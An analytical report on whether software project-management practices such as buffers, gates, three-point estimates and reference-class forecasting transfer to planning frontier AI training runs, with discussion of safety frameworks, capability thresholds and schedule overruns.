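# Managing uncertainty in software projects and in frontier AI development: what transfers and what does not

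## How software projects handle uncertainty, and how a frontier model is made

Software project management is the planning and control of work that produces software, and much of it deals with uncertainty. At the start of a project, the customer and the builders rarely know how much effort the work will take, when it will end, what the software will have to do, or how much of that will fit into the project. Engineers and managers have developed standard ways to cope with this, such as range estimates, reserves, gates, short iterations and gradual release.

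Frontier AI development is the making of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers also write software, and they set budgets and promise dates without knowing how the work will turn out. But they face one uncertainty that has no close counterpart in an ordinary software project. A new model may be able to do far more than its developer planned for, or may gain an ability much earlier than planned. Such a *capability jump* can improve the product and create a danger at the same time, for instance when the new ability is breaking into computer systems. It is therefore unclear which software practices still work for planning the training and release of these models.

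### Five practices from software

When a company is replacing its payroll system, a manager who asks when the new one will be ready may get a single date or a *range estimate*, which is a span of dates with probabilities, such as a 50% chance by March and a 90% chance by June. With a range, everyone who relies on the date can see how far it may slip and decide how much risk to take.

A *reserve* is time or money that a manager sets aside for problems nobody can list in advance. If the manager expects the work to end in March and promises the system for May, the two months between are a *schedule buffer*. Late tasks use up the buffer before they delay the promised date.

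A *gate* is a decision point where work can continue only if it meets stated criteria. The payroll project might have one just before the switch-over, where the new system must calculate last month's wages for every employee and match the old system's figures to the cent. If it doesn't, the old system stays in service.

*Short iterations* divide the work into pieces of a few weeks, each ending in something users can try. Users catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct, and the team plans the next piece using what it has just learned.

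*Gradual release* gives a new version to a few users first, say one department of forty people, and to everyone else once it has worked there. Projects usually combine it with *rollback*, which replaces a faulty version with the earlier one. An error in the wage calculation then affects forty payslips and lasts a month at most.

### From small experiments to release

A *training programme* is the whole effort to produce a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The stages of a programme are broadly the same across companies, though they overlap in practice. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes several of them in unusual detail.

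The work starts with small experiments. Here the developer decides on the design of the model, the mixture of training data and the training method. Microsoft AI used what it calls a scaling ladder, a family of models with the same basic design and increasing size. The smallest uses 365 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for each fragment of text it processes, and the largest about 36 billion. The team needed several sizes because an idea that helps a small model often helps a large one less. For the existing design, it fitted a curve of the form

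L = A·C^(−α) + E

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the cost of training, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α describe how fast the rest of the error falls. To judge a new idea, the team asked how much the old design would have to spend to reach the same error, and divided that by what the new one had spent. A result of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more. Changes that held up across sizes went into the next baseline, and the ladder started again.

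Most of the computing money goes into work of this sort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Final runs took about 12% of the equivalent spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but final runs took a minority of the budget at all three. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The research group Epoch AI notes that people in the field often call the preparatory experiments "derisking runs". This preparatory work is the easy part of the programme to plan, because it consists of many separate commitments and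 a team can drop any of them early.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This is a single large commitment, because the developer has to settle the model's size, the data and the number of chips beforehand. Microsoft AI trained on 30 trillion text fragments with 8,192 chips, and nobody changed the configuration during the run. At the roughly 20% of rated chip speed that the company reports, the run would take a little under three weeks without interruptions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model generally takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

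These commitments keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at around nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. A company planning its next pretraining run is therefore usually planning its largest project yet, and has few comparable past projects to estimate from.

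Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main decisions are which tasks to set, what to reward and when to stop. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged them and gave the merged model a final, lighter round of training. This stage is easier to interrupt than pretraining because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. A growing share of the surprises may also come from this stage, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation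 when the model is used.

In evaluation, testers measure what the finished or nearly finished model can do, including what harm it could do, and *red teams* try to make it misbehave. Microsoft AI ran such attacks throughout development and also had independent testers run them. Developers use the results to decide whether to proceed and with what protections. Testing delays a model that could be earning money. The benefit of that delay is uncertain because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

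*Internal use* begins when the developer's staff and systems start using the model, before any public release. The company decides who may use the model and what it may access, such as the company's code or the internet. The company commits little extra money at this stage, and outsiders know little about it. But the model is already acting on real systems, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

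Before releasing a model, a company must decide who may use it, in what form and under which restrictions. It may begin with *staged access*, giving the model to a few vetted users first and to more later. It also has to pay to run the model for its customers, which can be very expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment to computing of all kinds in 2026 at approximately $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. The form of release also determines whether the company can later withdraw the model. It can if customers use the model through the company's own servers, but not if it has published the parameters for anyone to download.

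### Thresholds, safeguards and safety frameworks

A new model's abilities are partly unknown until it exists, so several developers have written down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A *capability threshold* is a predefined level of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as securing it against theft, monitoring its use, training it to refuse certain requests or restricting who has access. A *safety framework* is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards and sets out which decisions follow. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

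OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought this possible, and it ran more evaluations before deciding on the designation, which meant stronger safeguards.

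In project terms, a safety framework is a set of gates, but its criteria differ from those in the payroll example. The payroll system fails its gate by doing too little, and the natural remedy is more work on the system. A model can reach a capability threshold by doing very well, in which case the safeguards need more work. The gates have also begun to move to points before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

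### The literature on ordinary AI projects

There is already a good deal of advice on managing AI projects, but most of it is for teams building products with AI inside rather than frontier models. Such a team might be building a fraud detector or a system that spots defects on a production line, and it worries that the model will be late, expensive or not good enough.

Google's *ML project planning*, a guide for machine-learning teams, explains why machine-learning projects are hard to schedule. In ordinary software, engineers can define the requirements, outline the components and estimate the effort from similar work, because there is usually a clear path to the solution. In machine learning, they have to find the path by trial and error. In one public competition, 350 teams raised prediction quality from 35% to 65% in the first few weeks. Over the next two weeks, the number of teams grew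 to 1,400, but the best result rose only to 68%. To manage this uncertainty, Google mainly recommends setting a time limit for each stage. A team allows two weeks to find out whether the data are available, two more to try a simple model, and perhaps two more for a neural network, and decides after each stage whether to continue.

In *Is PMBOK Guide the Right Fit for AI?*, Burdakov and Ahn (2025) ask how well the project management profession's standard handbook suits AI software. They draw on projects at Intel, where they work. They list five features that set AI projects apart: dependence on data, uncertainty and experimentation, iterative development, specialised expertise, and ethics. They observe that uncertainty in an AI project may stay constant or even grow as the experiments proceed, which matters for frontier work too. They recommend extra buffer time and additional time boxes for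 research in the early phases. They discuss safety as part of ethics, where they ask for robust design and human oversight. The hazards they name in their advice on data are bias, breaches of privacy or licensing law, and errors in the training set.

None of this is wrong for its purpose, but it assumes that a better model is good news. Google's guide does mention progress that comes faster than planned, but it treats an early breakthrough as a chance to solve the business problem sooner. It does not discuss a model whose new abilities would themselves be dangerous. That is reasonable for a defect detector, but a model like Astra may arrive before its safeguards are ready, and a plan that protects only against delay does not cover that risk.

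### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying a software practice over to frontier AI has three premises:

1. Software projects and frontier AI development both face outcomes that nobody knows when the work begins.
2. The practice helps with unknown outcomes through a mechanism that one can identify. A schedule buffer, for example, absorbs delay.
3. The conditions that this mechanism needs also hold in frontier AI development.

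If all three are true, the practice should help there as well. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The second depends on the practice's record in software, and some practices have a better record than others. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

*Certified Safe* (2024) illustrates the difficulty. It adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A regulator would authorise a large training run before it starts, agree a list of requirements with the company during the run, and allow deployment only after experiments had shown that the model met each one. The stages of model development fit this scheme well, as *Certified Safe* argues. But it also lists challenges, including writing a complete set of requirements, devising experiments that reliably show each one is met, and preventing a company from using the model internally without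 permission. The matching stages make it possible to introduce the checks, but whether the checks would stop a dangerous model depends on overcoming these challenges.

The following sections test the third premise for each practice. The premise may hold for some unknowns and not others. A buffer, for example, may protect a delivery date but do nothing about a capability jump. If the premise fails, the practice may still be useful in frontier AI, but its success in software is no longer a reason to rely on it, so it needs separate evidence.

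## Four kinds of project uncertainty, and which of them a training programme has

Before testing each practice, this report sorts the unknowns using the classification from *Managing Project Uncertainty*, a 2002 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by the management scholars Arnoud De Meyer, Christoph Loch and Michael Pich. They studied 16 projects, among them a drug, an airship and an iron-ore plant, by interviewing the teams and reading five years of project documents. Managers consistently overlooked the differences between types of uncertainty, although each type needs its own style of management.

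### The four kinds

*Variation* is the range in a task's cost or length that results from many small influences. In the payroll project, testing may take four weeks or six, depending on who falls ill and how many small errors turn up. The manager plans in detail, adds buffers, and steps in when a task drifts beyond set limits.

*Foreseen uncertainty* comes from events that the team can identify but cannot be sure will happen. For example, the payroll team may know that parliament is debating a new tax rule, and can prepare a plan for each outcome of the vote. The manager lists such events, prepares the responses and watches for signs that one is needed.

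*Unforeseen uncertainty* comes from influences that the team did not identify when it planned, so it has no contingency plan for them. Engineers call these influences unknown unknowns. The manager has to notice the surprise quickly, make a new plan, and persuade customers and suppliers to accept the changes.

*Chaos* means that the project lacks even stable goals and assumptions, so the team may end up making something quite different from what it set out to make. The manager tries things, keeps what works and redefines the project along the way. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006), a later paper by the same three authors, sets out only three types and omits chaos, but one of its examples fits chaos well. A German internet company began in 1999 with a pricing website for consumers, moved into software for industry, and by 2001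 was hoping to succeed with a ticket search engine for travel agents. One of its investors complained that this was nothing like what he had paid for.

The four kinds differ in what the team knows, not in how likely or serious an event is. An earth-moving company in California, another of the 2006 examples, could foresee wet soil but not prehistoric ruins. An archaeologist on the team might have foreseen both.

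### A model of what the team doesn't know

The same authors also put the idea into mathematics. Pich, Loch and De Meyer, in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, which also appeared in 2002, write the payoff of a project as

payoff = Π(M(ω, A), A)

Here ω is the starting state of the world, meaning everything that might influence the work, from the difficulty of the technical problem to the plans of competitors. A is the set of actions the team takes. M is the chain of cause and effect that turns the starting state and the actions into a final state, and Π is the value of reaching that final state through those actions. A team that knew ω and M exactly, and could do the calculation, would choose the A with the highest value.

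Real teams have only a list of events they can imagine, a probability for each, and their own rough version of M. In the model, the list is *payoff adequate* if any two states that the team treats as the same event would give the same payoff, whatever the team did. The team's version of M is *transition adequate* if it always allows for what really happens.

Suppose a developer's list includes the event "the new model is good at programming". This event covers both a state of the world in which the model just writes ordinary software well and one in which it can also break into computer systems. Releasing the model would be profitable in the first state and harmful in the second, so a list that treats them as one event is not payoff adequate.

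If both conditions hold, the team can decide in advance what it will do, including how it will respond to each piece of news. Pich and colleagues call this *instructionism*. It covers both fixed plans and contingency plans, and the team can calculate what the flexibility of a contingency plan is worth. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 if it is safe and −20 if it is dangerous, that holding it back is worth 0, and that there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. Releasing it regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. With a perfect test, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the test is worth 4.

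Without those conditions the team cannot do the calculation, because nobody can put a probability on an event they haven't thought of. The model has two other strategies for such cases. One is *learning*, in which the team looks for results that contradict its understanding of the project, revises that understanding and makes a new plan. Learning differs from following a contingency plan because the team cannot specify the new actions beforehand. The team therefore needs spare capacity for planning, and someone with the authority to change the project's targets.

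The other strategy is *selectionism*, or running several attempts and keeping the best. With m attempts, the payoff is

max(payoff₁, payoff₂, …, payoffₘ)

A team running parallel trials doesn't have to understand why one attempt works best, as long as it can tell which one does. This makes parallel trials useful when too many parts interact for anyone to predict the result. NASA used them for the lunar module in the 1960s, and carmakers sometimes develop several concepts into complete prototypes before choosing one.

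### Events in a training programme

Hardware failures are mostly variation. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 20 days, and each chip has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing on any given day. The run will have about 40 failures, and if the chips fail independently, the total will nearly always be between the high twenties and the low fifties. The developer can plan for these failures by keeping spare chips and saving copies of the model often. A design flaw shared by all the chips could stop the whole run, and it would be foreseen or unforeseen uncertainty rather than variation, depending on whether anyone had considered it.

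A model crossing a named capability threshold is a foreseen event. In the payoff model's terms, a safety framework is a contingency plan in which a test result is the news and a safeguard is the response. OpenAI's experience with Astra fits, since the company had thought the Critical level possible before Astra reached it.

A rival's release is also a foreseen uncertainty, because developers expect competitors to release new models but don't know when, or how good those models will be. Such a release mainly changes how much a developer loses by waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links a weak third quarter at Anthropic partly to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was and partly to users' complaints about Anthropic's own models.

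These two foreseen events can also interact. The planned response to a crossed threshold is to hold the model back, while the natural response to a strong rival is to release sooner. A company may have a sensible plan for each event but no plan for both happening in the same month. De Meyer, Loch and Pich noted in 2002 that companies implicitly treat events as independent when they attach a contingency plan to each item on a risk list.

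An ability or behaviour that nobody listed is unforeseen uncertainty. Suppose a developer tests for cyber and biological dangers, then finds that its model can imitate a particular person's writing well enough to fool that person's colleagues. The developer has no threshold, test or safeguard for this. It has to work out what the ability means and what to do about it, perhaps while training is on hold, as some of OpenAI's training was in 2026.

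Chaos is rare in a final training run, because the developer fixes the design, the data and the aim beforehand. Basic research comes closer to it, because a discovery there can change what kind of model the developer is trying to build.

### A threshold crossed far too early

Some events are harder to classify. Suppose a company expects its models to reach a dangerous level of cyber ability in month 18. The *safeguard lead time*, the time needed to build and test safeguards before anyone can rely on them, is nine months, so the company plans to start in month 9. If the model crosses the threshold in month 17, that is ordinary variation, which a month or two of buffer would cover. But if it crosses in month 6, the company will have a dangerous model and no safeguards until month 15, even if work on them starts that day.

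The company had listed the event, but it cannot now carry out its planned response, which was to apply the safeguards. The entry "threshold crossed" covered two situations with very different payoffs, one with working safeguards and one without, so the list was not payoff adequate. If the company had also ruled out a crossing in month 6, its version of M was wrong as well. For planning purposes, the early crossing was unforeseen, even though the company had named the threshold.

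The company can easily fix part of this by adding a separate entry, "threshold crossed before the safeguards are ready", and giving it a response that staff can carry out the same day, such as suspending all use of the model. That response works whenever the crossing happens. Deciding when to start building the safeguards is harder because it requires some idea of how early the crossing could come, and whether anyone can forecast that is disputed.

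### What risk registers miss

A *risk register* is a list of things that might go wrong, usually with a probability, an impact and a planned response for each. It is the standard tool for foreseen uncertainty. De Meyer and colleagues argue that it is counterproductive for unforeseen uncertainty because it leads managers to believe they have found and dealt with every risk.

Their main evidence is Circored, a plant that used a new hydrogen process to turn iron ore into briquettes. The companies behind it drew up detailed risk lists with preventive measures and planned responses. When they started the plant in 1999, they ran into one problem after another. Most of these problems were not on the lists, and the listed ones hardly occurred. Every repair took days because the team had to cool the plant, remove the explosive hydrogen and heat everything up again. After more than a year, the project's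 leaders had lost their credibility and their posts, though the plant eventually worked.

Circored shows that a careful list of possible problems can miss most of those that occur. It is weaker evidence that the list did any harm, because the team's preventive measures may have prevented some of the listed problems, and there was no similar plant without a list to compare it with.

The best reply to the critics is that most surprises could have been foreseen. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, a 2015 article by Tyson Browning and R. V. Ramasesh in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that many supposed unknown unknowns are things that no one has bothered to find out. In *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, Kim (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about risks that project teams failed to identify. Browning (2019) points out in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown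 unknowns” in projects* that investigators of disasters and overruns commonly discover that someone on the project knew the crucial fact, but it never reached the people in charge.

Browning's remedy is a more systematic search. It pairs each of six parts of a project (the intended result, the work, the people, the tools, the goals and the surroundings) with each of six sources of surprise, such as complexity, rapid change and a culture that punishes bad news, which gives 36 places to look. The methods include long interviews, independent reviews of the plan, and rewards for people who report problems.

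This is good advice, but it works best when the missing fact already exists. Once a developer has trained a model, a curious tester may uncover its abilities, or an engineer may already have seen something odd and not mentioned it. Before training, nobody in the company knows what the model will be able to do, so interviews can't reveal it. Browning's search should therefore help a good deal with finished and partly trained models, and much less with a model whose training hasn't begun.

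Pich and colleagues suggest writing down the gaps themselves, which is useful at that earlier stage. Their example is a team member who feels that regulation could seriously affect the project but can't say how. A developer might similarly record that it doesn't know what a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will add to a model's abilities. An entry like this has no probability and no planned response, but it is a reason to reserve time for extra tests.

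### Parallel trials at AI companies

AI developers already rely heavily on trying many things and keeping the best. The low share of spending that Denain and Wu found for final training runs suggests as much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress in the same way, as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

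(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

Doubling the computation alone then speeds up progress by about 37%, because someone still has to think of ideas worth testing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues, based on the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, that followers can't avoid the trials by copying the leaders either.

The spending figures are only rough evidence of parallel trials. They measure money rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of spending. MiniMax's 23% share for final runs also includes its Hailuo video models, and drops to about 12% without them. Anthropic published figures on its own computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), but they don't separate experiments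 from final runs. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computation for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Developers also learn from one round of experiments before they design the next. De Meyer and colleagues recommend combining learning with parallel trials when both are cheap. When both are expensive, they advise planning thoroughly and leaving some slack in the design, as Boeing did with the 777, whose first flying prototype it later sold. A developer's small experiments resemble the cheap case, and its final pretraining run resembles the 777. This is a problem for safety because a dangerous ability that appears only in large models will appear where the developer can experiment least.

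The choice between learning and parallel trials also depends on whether the team can tell which attempt is best. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* compared the two strategies in a simulation. Learning did better when there were unforeseeable factors and the team could not test its attempts in realistic conditions. *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) then studied 58 startups in Shanghai. Where unforeseeable uncertainty and complexity were both high, parallel trials were the better choice, but only if the company could wait to pick a winner until it had seen how each attempt did in the market.

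AI developers meet this condition for some purposes. They can directly measure how accurately a model predicts text, but when they want a model that is useful and safe, they usually have to choose using pre-release tests, which don't reliably predict either quality. Parallel trials are therefore better for finding an efficient design than for finding a safe model.

### When a failed trial does damage

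The formula for parallel trials counts only the best result. That is reasonable when the losing attempts are car prototypes that go into storage. If a losing attempt can do damage, the formula needs another term:

max(payoff₁, …, payoffₘ) − (harm₁ + … + harmₘ)

Suppose a company makes three independent attempts at a new model, each with a 40% chance of success and a 5% chance of a harmful surprise. Then

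chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

chance of at least one harmful surprise = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The first attempt adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 24 and the third 14.4, but each brings the same 5% chance of a harmful surprise. Leaving aside the cost of computing, the third attempt is worth making only if a surprise is less than about 2.9 times as bad as a success is good (14.4 ÷ 5). For the first attempt the limit is 8 times, so if a surprise would be ten times as bad, the company shouldn't make any attempts at these odds.

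A company's models tend to share data, code and training methods, so real attempts are not fully independent and are more likely to succeed or fail together. This lowers both the 78% and the 14%, and makes the extra attempts less valuable.

For most of the experiments in a training programme, the harm term is close to zero. A small model that predicts text badly can't do much, and the team deletes it. The harm term matters more once models are large and can use real tools while they train. Such a model may fail commercially and still be very good at breaking into computers, and a thief could steal it even after the company had rejected it. A developer that trains three candidates at that level has to secure and monitor all three, even though it will release only one.

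## Estimating time and cost: software's record, and training runs that slip

A training run can be late or expensive without endangering anyone, but its developer still has to plan for delay because rented chips cost money even when idle. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. Frontier development most resembles ordinary software in its time and cost problems, so software's estimating methods should be most likely to transfer here, though their record in software itself is mixed.

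### The cone of uncertainty

The best-known picture of how estimates improve is the *cone of uncertainty*, which starts wide and narrows as the project goes on. At the start, an estimate may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, so a team might guess anything from three months to four years for a project that will take one year. Once the team has a first set of requirements, the factor falls to two, and the range narrows to between six months and two years.

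The software engineer Barry Boehm published the diagram in 1981, and Steve McConnell made it popular in 1996. Boehm had set the ranges, including the factor of four, by his own judgement, and meant them to hold 80% of the time. *The Cone of Uncertainty* recounts how Laurent Bossavit, who had taught the diagram to other engineers, learned this from a footnote in the original. Many readers assumed that the diagram summarised data. A 1990 paper described the ranges as empirically validated, and McConnell cited that paper as research. Boehm and colleagues did later compare the model with records from the US Air Force and elsewhere.

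In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) tested whether uncertainty narrows as a project proceeds, using projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. The average project took twice as long as its first estimate, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. The range of error relative to the remaining work stayed almost the same throughout a project. For example, a team that estimates it has twelve months left may need twenty-four, and when it later estimates two months, it may need four. The possible delay is shorter by then, but the team is no better at estimating the remaining work.

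The Landmark data are now public and cover 121 completed projects with 882 estimates. Plotted against total duration, they do form something like a cone, but Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* points out that part of the shape is arithmetic. No sensible manager estimates a total shorter than the time already spent, so

actual duration ÷ estimated duration ≤ 1 ÷ fraction completed

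Halfway through a project, the actual duration can be at most twice the current estimate, and at 80% it can be at most 1.25 times, even if the manager has learned nothing.

*Cone of Uncertainty*, from McConnell's company Construx, now says that the cone represents the "best-case reduction in estimation error" over a project. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't tell a manager how accurate an ordinary team's estimates will be. Landmark's data cover only one company and leave out cancelled projects, so they can't settle the question for all software projects. But they do show that a plan shouldn't count on uncertainty falling just because time has passed.

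### Three-point estimates and overconfidence

A *three-point estimate* turns one person's judgement into a range. The estimator gives a best case a, a most likely case m and a worst case b, and the usual formulas are

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

Suppose that moving the old payroll records into the new system will take 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst. The mean is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks, and the standard deviation is (14 − 4) / 6, or about 1.7 weeks. The mean is higher than the most likely case because the worst case is 8 weeks longer than the most likely one, while the best case is only 2 weeks shorter.

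The method can also combine estimates for several tasks. Nine tasks like this one, done in sequence, take a mean of 63 weeks. If the tasks are independent, early finishes partly cancel late ones, and the standard deviation of the total is √9 × 1.7, or about 5 weeks. That gives a 90% range of roughly 55 to 71 weeks. But if one cause slows all nine, the standard deviation is 15 weeks and the range is about 38 to 88 weeks.

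All of this depends on people judging a best and a worst case accurately, which they generally can't do. According to *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, ranges that software teams call 90% certain typically contain the real effort only 60–70% of the time. If the payroll range of 4 to 14 weeks is that unreliable and effort follows a normal curve, the standard deviation is between 5 and 6 weeks, about three times what the formula gives.

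Industrial projects can do even worse. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, reviewed more than 100 projects at six organisations and found only three with records good enough to check the range estimated for each activity. The actual effort fell inside the range for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. The researchers also asked 20 professionals to estimate the effort for a finished project from its specification. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. All 20 gave a most likely figure that was too low, and only two of their 90% ranges included the actual figure.

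Asking for more certainty doesn't seem to help much. When the same researchers asked four groups of students for ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence, the ranges were about equally wide. One developer said a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence" to the manager. Feedback helps somewhat. Twelve professionals estimated 30 small tasks and learned the true effort after each one. The true effort fell within their 90% ranges on 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten. A frontier AI developer can't get the same feedback by practising on 30 pretraining runs in a row.

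### Average overruns and the fat tail

*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reviews the research and concludes that software projects take about 30% more effort than planned on average. The figure has changed little since the 1980s. Much of the overrun may come from how clients choose suppliers, since the supplier who underestimates the work most is likely to offer the lowest price and win the contract. Jørgensen finds no such bias in work that companies do for themselves. AI companies mostly train their own models, so the 30% figure shouldn't simply be added to their plans. But they face other pressures, such as a launch date the chief executive has already announced. People who know the desired answer before they estimate tend to estimate too close to it, often without noticing.

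Averages also hide the worst overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected cost data on 4,677 IT projects for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. The median project met its cost estimate, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects far exceeded theirs. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

The researchers found that large overruns follow a *power law*, in which extreme values are rare but much less rare than on a normal curve. For projects that cost at least twice their estimate, their fit implies

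chance of costing more than x times the estimate = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

About 41% of these projects go on to exceed four times the estimate, and 5% exceed twenty times. A distribution like this has no finite variance, so the three-point formula's standard deviation would have no true value to estimate. In a smaller sample of 962 projects, schedule overruns also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail and a finite variance.

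The real figures may be worse, because the sample excludes cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) found similar results in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from parts that depend on each other. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one component overran at random and passed its overrun on to every component connected to it. After 5,000 runs, the total costs followed a power law. The simulation shows only that dependence could produce the tail, because they included two components with very many connections and let each overrun spread at full size. The idea is still plausible for a training run, because thousands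 of chips have to work in step and one slow network can hold up all of them.

### Reference-class forecasting

*Reference-class forecasting* is one remedy for both optimism and narrow ranges. The planner at first ignores the details of the new project, looks at how far similar finished projects missed their estimates, and applies that spread to the new estimate. If nine out of ten past projects took between 0.9 and 2.2 times their estimates, then a ten-week estimate becomes a range of 9 to 22 weeks. The planner doesn't have to predict what might go wrong, because the past delays already include the effects of problems nobody foresaw.

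*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, which was in transport. Planners in Edinburgh expected a tram line to cost £320 million. Reviewers compared it with earlier projects and estimated that the city would need to budget £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in the prices of the original forecast. The reviewers' estimate was closer than the planners' but still much too low. The reviewers had warned that it was probably too low for a project at such an early stage.

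Finding the right projects to compare with is the difficult part. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of reference class a matter of "both art and science", and says that finding good projects with valid data takes the most time. Jørgensen finds that software estimates improve when similar past projects are available. But very large projects have few precedents, and there is no good method for estimating them.

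### What makes training runs late

Hardware failures are frequent during a training run, but a developer can forecast them well. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on as many as 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or nearly eight a day, and hardware caused most of them. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Two years earlier, Meta had needed at least 35 manual restarts over about two months to train OPT-175B on 992 chips. The largest clusters have grown a great deal since these runs, but after one week at the Llama 3 rate, a developer would have seen more than 50 failures on the same machines doing the same job, which is a better reference class than most projects ever have.

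It is harder to predict when a run will be ready to start. In *How I've run major projects* (2025), Ben Kuhn, who has led several urgent projects at Anthropic, describes a case in which newly arrived chips did unexpectedly poorly on one aspect of performance. The company supplying the computing power put many people on the problem, but they worked on the wrong improvements because Anthropic had given them an outdated benchmark. After that was sorted out, the supplier made changes and Anthropic tested them, over and over, until performance was good enough. Kuhn spoke to the supplier at nine in the morning and again at six in the evening, because delays in passing information between the companies were holding up the whole project.

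A simple model shows why this kind of work is so hard to schedule. Suppose each week-long round of fixing and testing has a one-in-three chance of solving the problem. The team should expect to need three rounds on average, and should allow six to be about 90% sure of success. If three rounds fail, the team should still expect to need three more, because past failures don't make the next attempt more likely to work. If the team doesn't know the odds, it should expect to need even longer, since repeated failure suggests that the problem is harder than it seemed. Landmark's projects looked much like this, in that uncertainty about the remaining work didn't shrink.

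OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4.5. In a video from April 2025, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, members of the team said that planning had begun about two years earlier, and that the company almost always starts a big run with some problems unsolved, choosing to fix them on the way rather than wait. One fault was a rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers. It caused several symptoms that had looked like separate bugs, and few people on the team had thought it the likely source.

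Engineering work on a model can also be late for the usual software reasons. During a sprint to release a new implementation of a model, Kuhn's team listed all the work in advance. From the list, they could see three months before launch that time would be tight, early enough to borrow someone from another team. But they massively underestimated several parts, because most members were too new to have done such work before. Kuhn adds that the team was "too cowardly" to put enough slack in the plan.

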